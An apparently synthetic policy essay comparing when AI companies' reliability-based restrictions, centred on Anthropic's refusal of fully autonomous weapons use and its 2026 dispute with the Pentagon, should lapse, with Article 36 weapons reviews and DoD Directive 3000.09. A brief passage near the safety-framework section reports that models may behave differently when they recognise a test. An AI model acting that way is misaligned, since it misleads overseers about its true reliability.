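# When AI Restrictions Based on Unreliability Should End, Compared with How States Review New Weapons

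## Restrictions that rest on unreliability, and the legal review of weapons

Companies that sell access to large AI models set usage policies, which are rules about what customers may do with a model. They enforce these rules by contract, by closing accounts or by training the model to refuse. They ban some uses, such as getting help to make a nerve agent, because of the danger, and a more capable model would only strengthen the case for such a ban. They ban others because current models make too many mistakes for the job. A company that bans a use for that reason has committed, at least in principle, to reconsider when models improve.

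A capability-conditioned restriction is a ban on a use of AI whose stated reason is that current systems cannot yet do it reliably or safely. A principled restriction is one whose stated reason would still hold if the system worked perfectly. As models improve, a principled restriction should stay in place, but a capability-conditioned one should eventually lapse, meaning that it ends because someone judges that its condition has been met. Who should make that judgement, and on what evidence, are open questions. States face a related problem with new weapons. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, requires them to decide before fielding a new weapon whether its use would break international law.

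### Two refusals in one statement

On 26 February 2026, Anthropic, the American company behind the Claude models, published a statement that contains both sorts of restriction. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. A fully autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

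He called surveillance of that kind "incompatible with democratic values". He argued that the government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and that powerful AI could assemble those scattered records into a picture of any person's life. On this reasoning, a more accurate model would make things worse because it would assemble a better picture, so the surveillance restriction is a principled one.

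Amodei reasoned differently about weapons. He called the partially autonomous weapons now used in Ukraine vital, and acknowledged that fully autonomous ones "may prove critical for our national defense". He objected to fully autonomous weapons for now because frontier systems, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, are "simply not reliable enough". Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon on research to make them more reliable, which suggests that his objection was not one of principle. The Pentagon had not accepted the offer.

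Reliability is only one of three conditions in the passage. Amodei added that without "proper oversight" such weapons could not exercise the judgement that trained troops show every day, and that they need "proper guardrails, which don't exist today". Reliability is a property of a model, or of a model inside a particular weapon, while oversight is something an army does. Guardrails could mean software that limits where a weapon may fire, rules of engagement, or a statute, and Amodei did not say which. Read literally, the passage implies that even a model that never made an error would not end the restriction, because someone would still have to supply the oversight and the guardrails.

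The passage also specifies no test or failure rate, meaning the share of uses, under stated conditions, in which a system does something other than what it should. The conditions matter because finding a tank in open desert is a different task from telling a fighter from a farmer in a village, and a model could be ready for the desert years before it is ready for the village. The remark about troops suggests a human standard, but Amodei left open whether a model would have to equal an average soldier, equal a very good one, or beat both by some margin.

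He also did not say who would be the judge. He wrote that Anthropic will not "knowingly" provide a product that puts troops and civilians at risk, and "knowingly" suggests that the company would rely on its own knowledge. It is natural for a company to write this about its own product, but it is close to what the Pentagon found intolerable.

Amodei's emails and an earlier essay make the distinction between the two restrictions somewhat less clear. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), he told Pentagon officials by email that, based on its training and testing, Claude was not safe for either use. A model used for domestic surveillance, for instance, might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But in a January 2026 essay, he had discussed both subjects as possible abuses of AI by democracies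 and called for "bright red lines". So the surveillance ban also has a reliability argument, and the weapons ban may also rest on principle. If it does, it is harder to know when the weapons ban will end, since a company with a principled objection could still refuse after its reliability condition was met. The stated reason for the weapons restriction makes it capability-conditioned, but whether that is the whole reason would become clear only once the models were good enough.

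### The dispute with the Pentagon

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024 and got their own version, Claude Gov, in March 2025. The military usage policy contained both restrictions throughout. The Pentagon did not at first treat the restrictions as a danger. It granted Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million.

The dispute began that autumn, when the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a new military platform. The Pentagon (the Department of Defense, which the administration now also calls the Department of War) told Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and accept a clause permitting the military to use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic dropped all but two of its restrictions. On 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put the clause into every contract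 to buy AI services.

Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, later declared that Anthropic's leaders had told him in December 2025 that the military would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. If his account is right, there was a rudimentary procedure for lifting the ban for a single operation, though a military would understandably dislike having to use it. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any say over operations beyond its usage policies.

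On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label the company a supply chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that someone might use to sabotage government systems, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Amodei published his refusal on 26 February, pointing out that the first threat treated the company as a danger and the second treated Claude as essential.

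On the day of the deadline, President Donald Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth announced the label and told military contractors to end all commercial dealings with the company. In early March he formally applied the label under two statutes. One, from 2010, concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. The other, from 2018, refers to "any person" who may do so or "otherwise manipulate" a system. Congress required challenges under the 2018 statute to go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Anthropic therefore sued in two courts on 9 March, and they disagreed.

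Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, provisionally blocked the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising it, and had denied the company due process. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the 2010 statute's definition of a risk. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose its AI suppliers.

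On 25 September a D.C. Circuit panel reached the opposite result on the 2018 statute, by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) found "ample support" for the exclusion. He reasoned that restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped tasks that government users requested, and that a dispute over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an overseas operation had then left the Pentagon unsure that the model would perform when needed. He rejected the free-speech claim because the Pentagon had acted on Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not on its support for regulating AI. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes the majority's view that "it is the President and the Secretary of War" who must balance the competing risks.

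Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that a supplier's "honest and upfront" enforcement of its own limits is not among the dangers for which the 2018 law allows a blacklisting (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Frazier (2026) also argues, in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, that the majority misread the statute by relying on a dictionary where Congress's own words point to different threats.

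Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling leaves American companies open to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. Lin's judgment remained in effect after the panel ruled, so only one of the two labels on Anthropic still applies.

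The courts also described the restrictions differently. Katsas stressed limits inside the model. Lin found that the military usage policy was purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it. She traced the best-known refusal, at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, to that agency's use of the ordinary commercial model. The difference affects how a restriction ends, because two parties can quickly remove a clause from a contract, while removing a refusal that comes from training may require a new model.

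Neither court had to decide whether Claude could safely run a weapon, but unreliability came up anyway, and the judges held it against the company. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that "the model is still unpredictable" and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". The majority later wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and wrecking military operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

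Both sides complain of unreliability, but Anthropic fears a weapon that attacks the wrong thing, while the Pentagon fears a model that stops working when someone gives it an order. Reducing one kind of failure can increase the other. A system that holds fire whenever a target is uncertain will probably hit fewer civilians, but it will also fail more often to attack legitimate targets. Anyone who sets a failure rate as the condition for a restriction to lapse has to say which of these counts as a failure and how to weigh one against the other.

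The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a briefing from the research arm of the US Congress updated on 21 April, reports that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model within autonomous weapons. This finding covers only what is public, and it is already old by the standards of this field. The briefing also cites reports that the military used Claude in the January 2026 operation to capture the Venezuelan president, Nicolás Maduro, and notes that the Pentagon has not disclosed the full range of its uses. If the briefing is right, there is no public record of frontier models choosing targets for American forces that could help anyone judge whether the restriction is still needed.

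### What Article 36 asks

Article 36 also requires a decision before there is a field record. Each state that has joined the Protocol must review any new weapon or method of warfare during its "study, development, acquisition or adoption". The state must determine whether using it would, "in some or all circumstances", violate the Protocol or any other international law that binds the state. Lawyers call this an Article 36 review. The United States never ratified the Protocol and reviews its weapons under its own rules.

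The standard handbook is *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006), from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the laws of war. The ICRC reasons that the duty to review new weapons arguably falls on every state, even those that no treaty obliges to do so, because a state that may not use illegal weapons has to find out which weapons are illegal.

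A reviewer first checks whether the weapon is specifically banned. The treaties listed by the ICRC include bans on small explosive projectiles (1868), poison gas, biological weapons, chemical weapons, blinding lasers (1995) and anti-personnel mines (1997). A treaty binds only the states that joined it, though some of the bans bind all states under customary law. If a ban that binds the state covers the weapon, the reviewer can stop there. None of the listed treaties is about autonomy, so for a weapon that runs on an AI model, the reviewer would go on to the general rules.

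Reviewers rely mainly on two general rules. The first bans indiscriminate weapons, which would strike soldiers and civilians without distinction because their users cannot direct them at a specific military objective or cannot limit their effects as the Protocol requires. The second bans weapons that cause superfluous injury or unnecessary suffering. To apply it, the reviewer weighs the expected wounds, the likely mortality and any lasting disability against the military purpose. A shell wounds in the same way whether a person or a machine chose the target, so the second rule has little to do with autonomy as such.

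Reliability matters in legal review largely because of the rule against indiscriminate weapons. The ICRC lists the accuracy and reliability of the targeting mechanism, including failure rates, among the facts a reviewer should consider. A weapon whose model confused tanks with buses often enough would break the rule, because nobody could aim it. The ICRC doesn't give an error rate at which this happens.

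Other rules address severe damage to the environment and attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive relative to the military advantage. If no treaty or custom covers a weapon, the reviewer should turn to the Martens clause, an 1899 provision that appeals to the principles of humanity and the dictates of public conscience.

The phrase "in some or all circumstances" allows for answers between yes and no. A reviewer considers the weapon's normal or expected use and does not have to foresee every possible misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost anything. A weapon with a very wide blast may be lawful against a military column in empty country but hard to use lawfully in a town. In such a case, the ICRC recommends that the reviewer either attach conditions to the approval, which then go into the rules of engagement, or ask for changes to the weapon before approving it.

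### Legal review, testing and policy approval

Public debate often confuses this legal check with two others. To see how they differ, suppose an army wants a small armed drone with an onboard model that picks out armoured vehicles.

In test and evaluation, engineers fly the drone many hundreds of times at a range to measure how well and how safely it works. They might report that it chose the wrong object in two flights out of a hundred over open desert, and in fifteen out of a hundred at the edge of a town. Lawyers then use those figures and the plans for the drone's use to judge whether it would break a rule. They might well clear it for the desert and bar it from the town. In policy approval, someone with authority then decides whether the army should have the drone at all, given its cost, the danger to the army's own troops, the reaction of allies and other factors. For certain autonomous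 weapons, the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 adds a review by senior officials to this stage.

Whether a weapon is reliable, whether it is lawful, and whether a government wants to use it are separate questions. A torpedo that sinks to the seabed without exploding half the time is unreliable but lawful. A poisoned bullet is illegal everywhere, even if it always hits its target. A government can also reject a weapon that is both lawful and reliable because it does not want to be the first to use it.

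Amodei's conditions fit this scheme fairly easily. Reliability falls under test and evaluation, while oversight and guardrails fall mostly under policy approval and the orders that follow from it. He did not argue that fully autonomous weapons would be unlawful, whereas "any lawful use" sets only a legal limit, so the two sides were largely answering different questions. A weapon can err too often for any careful engineer to approve it and still have some lawful use. Without the vendor's restriction, only the Pentagon's own testing and approval process can keep such a weapon off the battlefield.

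According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, the Pentagon and outside cloud providers run their own security tests and evaluations before each new Claude model enters service. They give the model prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises this work. The Pentagon therefore has some means of checking a vendor's judgement, but good answers to an analyst's prompts are weak evidence that a model can choose targets reliably.

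### How far the comparison carries

The people who conduct Article 36 reviews are in much the same position as a company with a capability-conditioned restriction, because both have to decide before there is any experience of real use. The ICRC wants a first review at the design stage and insists on one before the state signs a purchase or production contract, so reviewers work from specifications, prototypes and trials. A company deciding whether its model is ready for a forbidden use has only simulations and tests to go on, because its own ban prevents the experience that would settle the question.

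States and AI companies also have a stake in the outcome of their own reviews. Most states that review weapons do so inside the ministry of defence, which wants to buy them, and the ICRC urges that the reviewing body be impartial. A company that judges its own model has money at stake. Anthropic told the court that it could lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if the government's measures stood in full. Its financial interest in lifting restrictions conflicts with its interest in protecting its reputation for caution.

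Two of the ICRC's points apply almost unchanged to AI restrictions. First, a state that buys a weapon must conduct its own review and cannot simply rely on the manufacturer's opinion that the weapon is lawful. Likewise, if Anthropic lifted its restriction, the Pentagon would still have to check for itself. Second, a weapon needs a new review when it is modified or when new evidence about its performance comes to light. Anthropic replaces each Claude model with a newly trained one, so a finding that one model is reliable enough would not automatically cover its successor.

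The comparison fails when a weapon is lawful but unreliable. A reviewer who finds that a weapon breaks no rule has to approve it, however poorly it works, whereas a capability-conditioned restriction stays in place until somebody shows that the system works. A favourable Article 36 review of a model-driven weapon would therefore not show that Anthropic's condition had been met. However, if a reviewer rejected the weapon because nobody could aim it, that would be a strong reason to keep the restriction.

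A defence ministry bound by Article 36 must also have a new weapon reviewed by a fixed point, before it signs the contract. Anthropic's restriction has no equivalent requirement. Amodei did not tie the end of the weapons restriction to a date, a model release or any other event, so the company could release better models for years without having to reconsider it.

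## The case for leaving the decision to the company that makes the model

For now, Anthropic decides by default when its weapons restriction should lapse. There is a serious argument for leaving it that way.

A developer sees more of its model's failures than anyone else. Its engineers choose the training data, watch the model go wrong during training and hear about errors from customers in many lines of work. The Pentagon also tests each new Claude model, but only once the model is finished. The developer may also learn from military use. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes contracts that the Pentagon signed with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI in July 2025, which The Intercept obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. All four provide for data to pass in both directions between the Pentagon and the company.

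A manufacturer can also refuse to sell a product for a job the product cannot do safely. A firm that makes swimming-pool pumps can refuse, without anyone's permission, to sell them for use in heart-lung machines. If it did sell one to a hospital for that use and a patient died, few people would blame the hospital alone. Amodei relied on this idea in his February refusal and returned to it in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argued there that the size of AI's risks depends on choices, including whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back when something looks wrong.

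Anthropic has shown some willingness to do so. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Its offer of joint research with the Pentagon also counts in its favour, since a company that wanted a permanent excuse to refuse would be unwise to offer research that could remove it. The Pentagon did not accept the offer, so it was not tested.

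These arguments support a company's right to refuse much better than a right to approve. If the people who built a model think it unfit for a weapon, that is a good reason to keep it out of one, but their opinion that it is fit deserves less weight, because they know little about the weapon, the terrain or the enemy's tricks, and because they are selling the model. One could therefore reasonably hold that the developer's consent should be necessary for ending a restriction, but not sufficient.

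### How earlier restrictions ended

AI companies have loosened their rules on military use several times since January 2024, and their stated reasons suggest how they would decide when to end a restriction based on unreliability.

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activities with a high risk of physical harm, including "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The new version banned using the service to harm oneself or others and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but dropped "military and warfare". According to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024), OpenAI did not announce the deletion. It later said it wanted clearer rules and hoped to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. A spokesperson quoted by Verdict added that the old wording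 had left it unclear whether such projects were allowed.

Neither explanation concerned reliability, and the available evidence suggested that the technology was still not reliable enough. Two months earlier Kathleen Hicks, then deputy secretary of defense, had cautioned that most available AI products were not yet "technically mature enough" to meet the Pentagon's ethical principles. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written a paper with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the new policy emphasised legality over safety. She expected models this inaccurate to add to civilian casualties if armies used them in war.

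Meta's *Llama 2 Acceptable Use Policy* forbade using Llama, its family of downloadable models, for "Military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". In November 2024, Meta kept the ban but made an exception for US defence and security agencies and their contractors. Clegg (2024), then Meta's president of global affairs, announced the exception in *Open Source AI Can Help America Lead in AI*. His reasons were American security and growth, and the hope that American open models would prevail over Chinese ones. Fortune (2024) saw the post mainly as an attempt to present Meta's version of open-source AI as the correct one. Clegg included no test results, although one of the contractors he named was adapting Llama to help plan operations and find adversaries' weak points.

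Meta soon extended the exception to Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and it announced a wider group of allies in *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025). The ban still appears in Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy*, so anyone who read only that document would think armies could not use the model. An agency whose use remains forbidden can write to Meta, which considers requests "on a case-by-case basis" according to its *Troubleshooting & FAQ* page, but the page lists no criteria.

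The argument from the developer's knowledge hardly applies to Llama. Once a customer downloads a model, Meta cannot see what the customer asks it or how it answers. Meta also tells governments that they can run Llama on devices in the field. If a Llama model on a drone began to mistake ambulances for troop carriers, Meta might never find out and could not switch the model off.

Google's pledge was a principled restriction. In *AI at Google: our principles* (2018), Google promised not to design or deploy weapons, or other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people or directly help others do so. But *AI Principles*, another edition of the same list, warned that the list "may evolve" as the company gained experience.

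In February 2025 Google dropped the list. In a post titled *Responsible AI*, it promised instead to assess whether the benefits of specific work "substantially outweigh potential risks" and to stay consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. It explained that AI had become a general-purpose technology, that countries were competing to lead in it, and that democracies should win. Google also mentioned more than 300 of its research papers on responsibility and safety but did not connect any of them with weapons.

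None of these three companies had justified its ban by saying that models were unreliable, so none strictly owed the public proof that models had improved. Their record is therefore weak evidence of how a restriction tied to a model's capability would end. It is better evidence of what motivates the companies, which explained their decisions by citing customers, competitors and national security, but never a model's performance. Google's reversal also suggests that restrictions based on principle are not especially durable.

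### The agreements of 2026

OpenAI came closest to ending a restriction because the condition for ending it had been met. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company had stayed out of classified work because it "did not feel that our safeguards and systems were ready", but now thought they were. OpenAI would run the models on cloud servers, keep control of its safety filters and involve its own security-cleared staff. The announcement describes these safeguards but contains no test results. OpenAI reached the agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline ran out, and acknowledged that it also wanted to calm the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI companies. An outsider cannot tell whether the safeguards were ready by then.

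OpenAI kept a ban on its models being used to "independently direct autonomous weapons", but the contract applies it only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". OpenAI says this locks in the rules as they stood at signing. Howard and Versweyveld (2026) argue in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* that it does not, based on the published wording and 150 years of Supreme Court precedent. If they are right, the Pentagon could loosen this contract term by rewriting its own policy, however unreliable the models were. A practical obstacle would remain, because OpenAI supplies the models only through the cloud and believes that a fully autonomous weapon would need one on board.

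Google's classified agreement, signed in April 2026, appears to give the company even less control. According to an account in the Jerusalem Post that Reuters could not verify, both parties agree that the system should not be used for autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". Under the same reported terms, Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions and must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI both claim to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance, but critics argue that the contract language is not legally binding.

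More than 600 Google employees urged their chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse classified work, according to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects*. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Turner, a researcher who later resigned from the company's AI laboratory, recalls senior managers insisting that Google would not cave. His account is partisan, since he campaigned against the deal. But it points to a problem with the claim that the developer knows best, because the people in a company who know most about a model's failures are usually researchers, who do not sign the contracts.

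Companies sometimes stop projects on their own judgement. In February Google withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms, after what Tom's Hardware describes as an internal ethics review.

Anthropic has also loosened its own rules, and not only in its talks with the Pentagon. *Big AI Pursues Military Contracts* reports that the company began offering Claude to US intelligence and defence agencies around the time Meta opened Llama to them.

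### Thresholds in company safety frameworks

AI companies sometimes commit in advance to act on test results, though for a different purpose. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), its voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, took effect on 8 July, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy matches safeguards to levels of capability. For example, once a model could significantly help someone with an undergraduate science degree make a chemical or biological weapon of catastrophic power, Anthropic undertakes to filter dangerous requests, control access and protect the model against theft.

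Anthropic will treat AI research as automated if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. So a company can write a fairly definite threshold for something hard to measure, but Anthropic has not done so for weapons. Its framework covers only catastrophic risks and leaves other concerns to documents such as the usage policy.

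Anthropic adds safeguards under the framework when evidence shows that a model is more capable, but it would lift the weapons restriction when evidence shows that a model is more reliable. In both cases, the company can sell more if lenient tests miss a dangerous ability or discount a model's errors.

However, a lack of evidence favours release under the framework but refusal under the weapons restriction. If Anthropic ran no tests, nobody would discover that a new model could help make a biological weapon, so no threshold would trigger extra safeguards and the model would go on sale. Anthropic's Risk Reports, which regularly assess the dangers of its models, are partly a guard against this. But without tests, nobody would discover that the model was reliable enough for a weapon either, so that ban would stay. Caution about weapons seems right, given the harm a mistake can do, but it means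 the Pentagon must meet a standard that the company has not stated, partly with evidence that the company holds.

Reliability is also harder to prove than capability. A model that designs a working nerve agent once has shown that it can, but picking the right target once is almost no evidence that it will do so the next thousand times, in fog, against an enemy trying to fool it. A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test, and Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists as a limitation that such awareness may be more common than the company believes. A model that took special care during tests would look more reliable than it would be in combat.

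Mistakes in the two cases also affect different people. A needless safeguard against biological weapons mostly costs Anthropic some sales and annoys some biologists. Lifting the weapons restriction too early could kill civilians who had no say in the decision, while keeping it too long could lead to the deaths of soldiers whom a reliable autonomous weapon would have protected. A company has no special competence to weigh those deaths.

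### No stated threshold

Critics can fairly complain that nobody can meet a standard Anthropic has not stated. Anthropic's defenders might reply that any number set in February 2026 would have been arbitrary, and that a contractor could tune a system to pass a known test. Anthropic gives a similar reason for being vague in its own framework. It writes that it "cannot presently give highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and asks developers for strong arguments instead.

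The reply is a good reason not to set a number, but it doesn't justify having no procedure. Anthropic could state which weapons and conditions it would consider first, what kinds of trial it would accept, who outside the company would check the trials, and how often it would reconsider the restriction. It already aims to have credible, independent outsiders review its Risk Reports, but it has no comparable arrangement for the weapons restriction.

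A written threshold would not bind Anthropic for long if the company could rewrite it. Anthropic issued five versions of the framework between February and July 2026, and the August *Risk Report* notes updated thresholds for both automated AI research and novel biological and chemical weapons. Some revision is sensible in a field that moves this fast. But the February version also removed a commitment, described by Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, to pause development if Anthropic could not put the required safeguards in place. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, approved of the company's honesty but concluded that it would now rely on "reasonable-to-us arguments".

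Anthropic concedes that developers may differ greatly in what they consider good risk assessment. It thinks third parties should probably decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. If that is right for biological weapons, it is hard to see why Anthropic should have the final say on whether its own model is fit for a drone.

### Money and democratic authority

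The commercial objection is that a company that finds its model ready for weapons can compete for more military contracts. Amodei can point to occasions when Anthropic chose to lose money. He wrote in February that it had given up several hundred million dollars in revenue by cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This is evidence of restraint, although that decision pleased the American government and the weapons restriction displeased it.

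Anthropic could equally be tempted to protect its reputation by keeping the restriction after good evidence had arrived. Which interest prevails will depend on how much the next contract is worth and how embarrassing a reversal would be, not on whether the model works.

Pentagon officials objected more to a private company setting limits on the armed forces of an elected government. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael accused Amodei of wanting "to personally control the U.S military". The D.C. Circuit majority also thought balancing such risks was the government's job. Amodei had written in his statement that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, and that it was free to choose another contractor. He promised to help with a smooth handover.

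Events have mostly supported him on this point, because the government has so many AI suppliers that one of them can hardly control it. On 1 May the Pentagon named eight companies with agreements to provide AI on classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny*. By September it expected to finish moving all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models within weeks, Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

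But if the Pentagon can replace Anthropic so easily, the company's refusal does little to keep unreliable models out of weapons. Anthropic used the same reasoning to defend its new safety framework, which it published two days before Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". For weapons, that argument would favor continuing to supply the Pentagon on the Pentagon's terms, since a less careful company might otherwise take Anthropic's place.

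Anthropic could answer, without contradicting itself, that the framework is about the total risk to the world, while refusing to sell an unfit product is about its own conduct. That answer gives Anthropic good grounds for keeping Claude out of a weapon but leaves the Pentagon to decide whether another company's model is reliable enough to use in one.

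## The case for leaving the decision to the armed forces

The Pentagon has a good claim to that decision. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong people, a court martial can try the officer who launched it, Congress can question the secretary of defence and cut his budget, and voters can remove the president. None of these checks applies to the head of an AI company. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on a June 2026 presidential memorandum about military AI describes a chain of command running "from the American people through their elected President to the warfighter". A company that decides which weapons an army may have is outside that chain, even if it decides well.

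The armed forces also know the conditions in which they will use a weapon, and can often choose them. A commander who knows that an area is empty of civilians can order a drone's crew to keep it there. Anthropic's engineers would not know where the civilians were or what the crew had been ordered to do. The company's usage policy has to cover every weapon and every battlefield, so it is bound to forbid some uses that would have been safe.

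Waiting also carries risks. Russia's V2U drone can reportedly find, choose and attack targets even where jamming has cut its radio link, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. *Defining Autonomy* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture" and that American forces should learn in their own exercises how autonomous systems fail. AI companies can't run such exercises with live weapons and real jamming, as an army can. The paper also argues that private companies could write the software that coordinates a drone force but should not control it, just as they should not control the nuclear arsenal, because a chief executive's decision could then disarm the country.

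Soldiers stand closest to their weapons, so they have their own reasons to want them to be reliable. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official who oversaw the last revision of the rules on autonomous weapons, said he trusts the military to put reliability first, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Those rules are in Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, does not ban fully autonomous weapons. It classifies weapons by what the operator does and requires senior officials' approval for some of them.

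The directive classes a weapon as autonomous if it selects and attacks its own targets, even if an operator is watching and can stop it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. If a soldier picks out a particular column of tanks and sends an armed drone to attack it, the drone is semi-autonomous. If the soldier instead tells the drone to search a valley and attack any tank it finds, the drone is autonomous, because a type of vehicle does not count as a specific target group.

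The drone that searches the valley would need senior review twice. The first review comes before formal development, when a weapon goes from an experiment to a full programme. The under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must all approve. The second comes before the military puts the weapon into operational use. For this review, the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment takes the place of the research under secretary, and all three must again approve. The officials have the support of a working group that includes representatives of the Pentagon's lawyers, testers and AI office.

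In the first review, the officials mostly examine designs and plans. The drone must be designed to finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended, or to break off or ask the operator for instructions if it can't. The design must also account for risks to anything that is not a target, and the army must have a plan for testing it. By the second review, tests must have assessed the drone under realistic conditions, including possible enemy action, and shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves. Someone must also be monitoring for changes in the environment or in the drone's data that could cause failures. Lawyers do a preliminary review for the first stage and a full one for the second.

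At both stages the officials must also verify that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is looser than it may sound. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that people must be involved in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but need not control it manually. A soldier who knows how the drone behaves and chose the valley and the time might have exercised enough judgement without seeing any tanks. The government has called "appropriate" a flexible term whose meaning can differ between weapons, or between functions of the same weapon.

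### Testing and retesting

The testing rules are broader than the rules on senior review, covering both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons regardless of how they are purchased. Engineers must check that the hardware and software meet their specifications, then test the weapon in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts. They must also look for unexpected behaviour and test the weapon's resistance to cyberattack. If the weapon uses AI, they must confirm that they can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new data.

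After the first full operational trials, any change to the system must be tested to show that it has not degraded critical safety features. If a software update gives the drone a new operating state, such as a mode for hunting at night, the director of operational test and evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, can order separate trials of that mode. The services must also watch for changes in the battlefield that call for more testing, even if the weapon stays the same.

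After larger changes, a previously approved weapon must go back to the senior officials for two new reviews. This applies if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so much that the old approval no longer covers it. Replacing a frontier model with its successor would plausibly be a large enough change of algorithm, although the directive leaves room for argument about what counts as "substantially" different.

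The Department of Defense also defines what counts as a failure, which Amodei left open. The directive counts both an attack on the wrong thing and a weapon's inability to perform as failures. Minimising failures therefore means reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", not achieving the lowest possible risk by never attacking. A drone that never attacked a doubtful target would not pass merely because it had harmed nobody.

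However, the directive sets no minimum thresholds for risk or reliability. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing how they are set. Testing must provide "sufficient confidence", to a standard that depends on how much harm an error could do. Criticism of Anthropic for naming no failure rate would also apply to the Pentagon.

### Exemptions and waivers

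Many weapons do not need review by the senior officials. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines, unarmed vehicles, or systems that are not weapons. Among the weapons it does cover, four groups need testing but no senior review.

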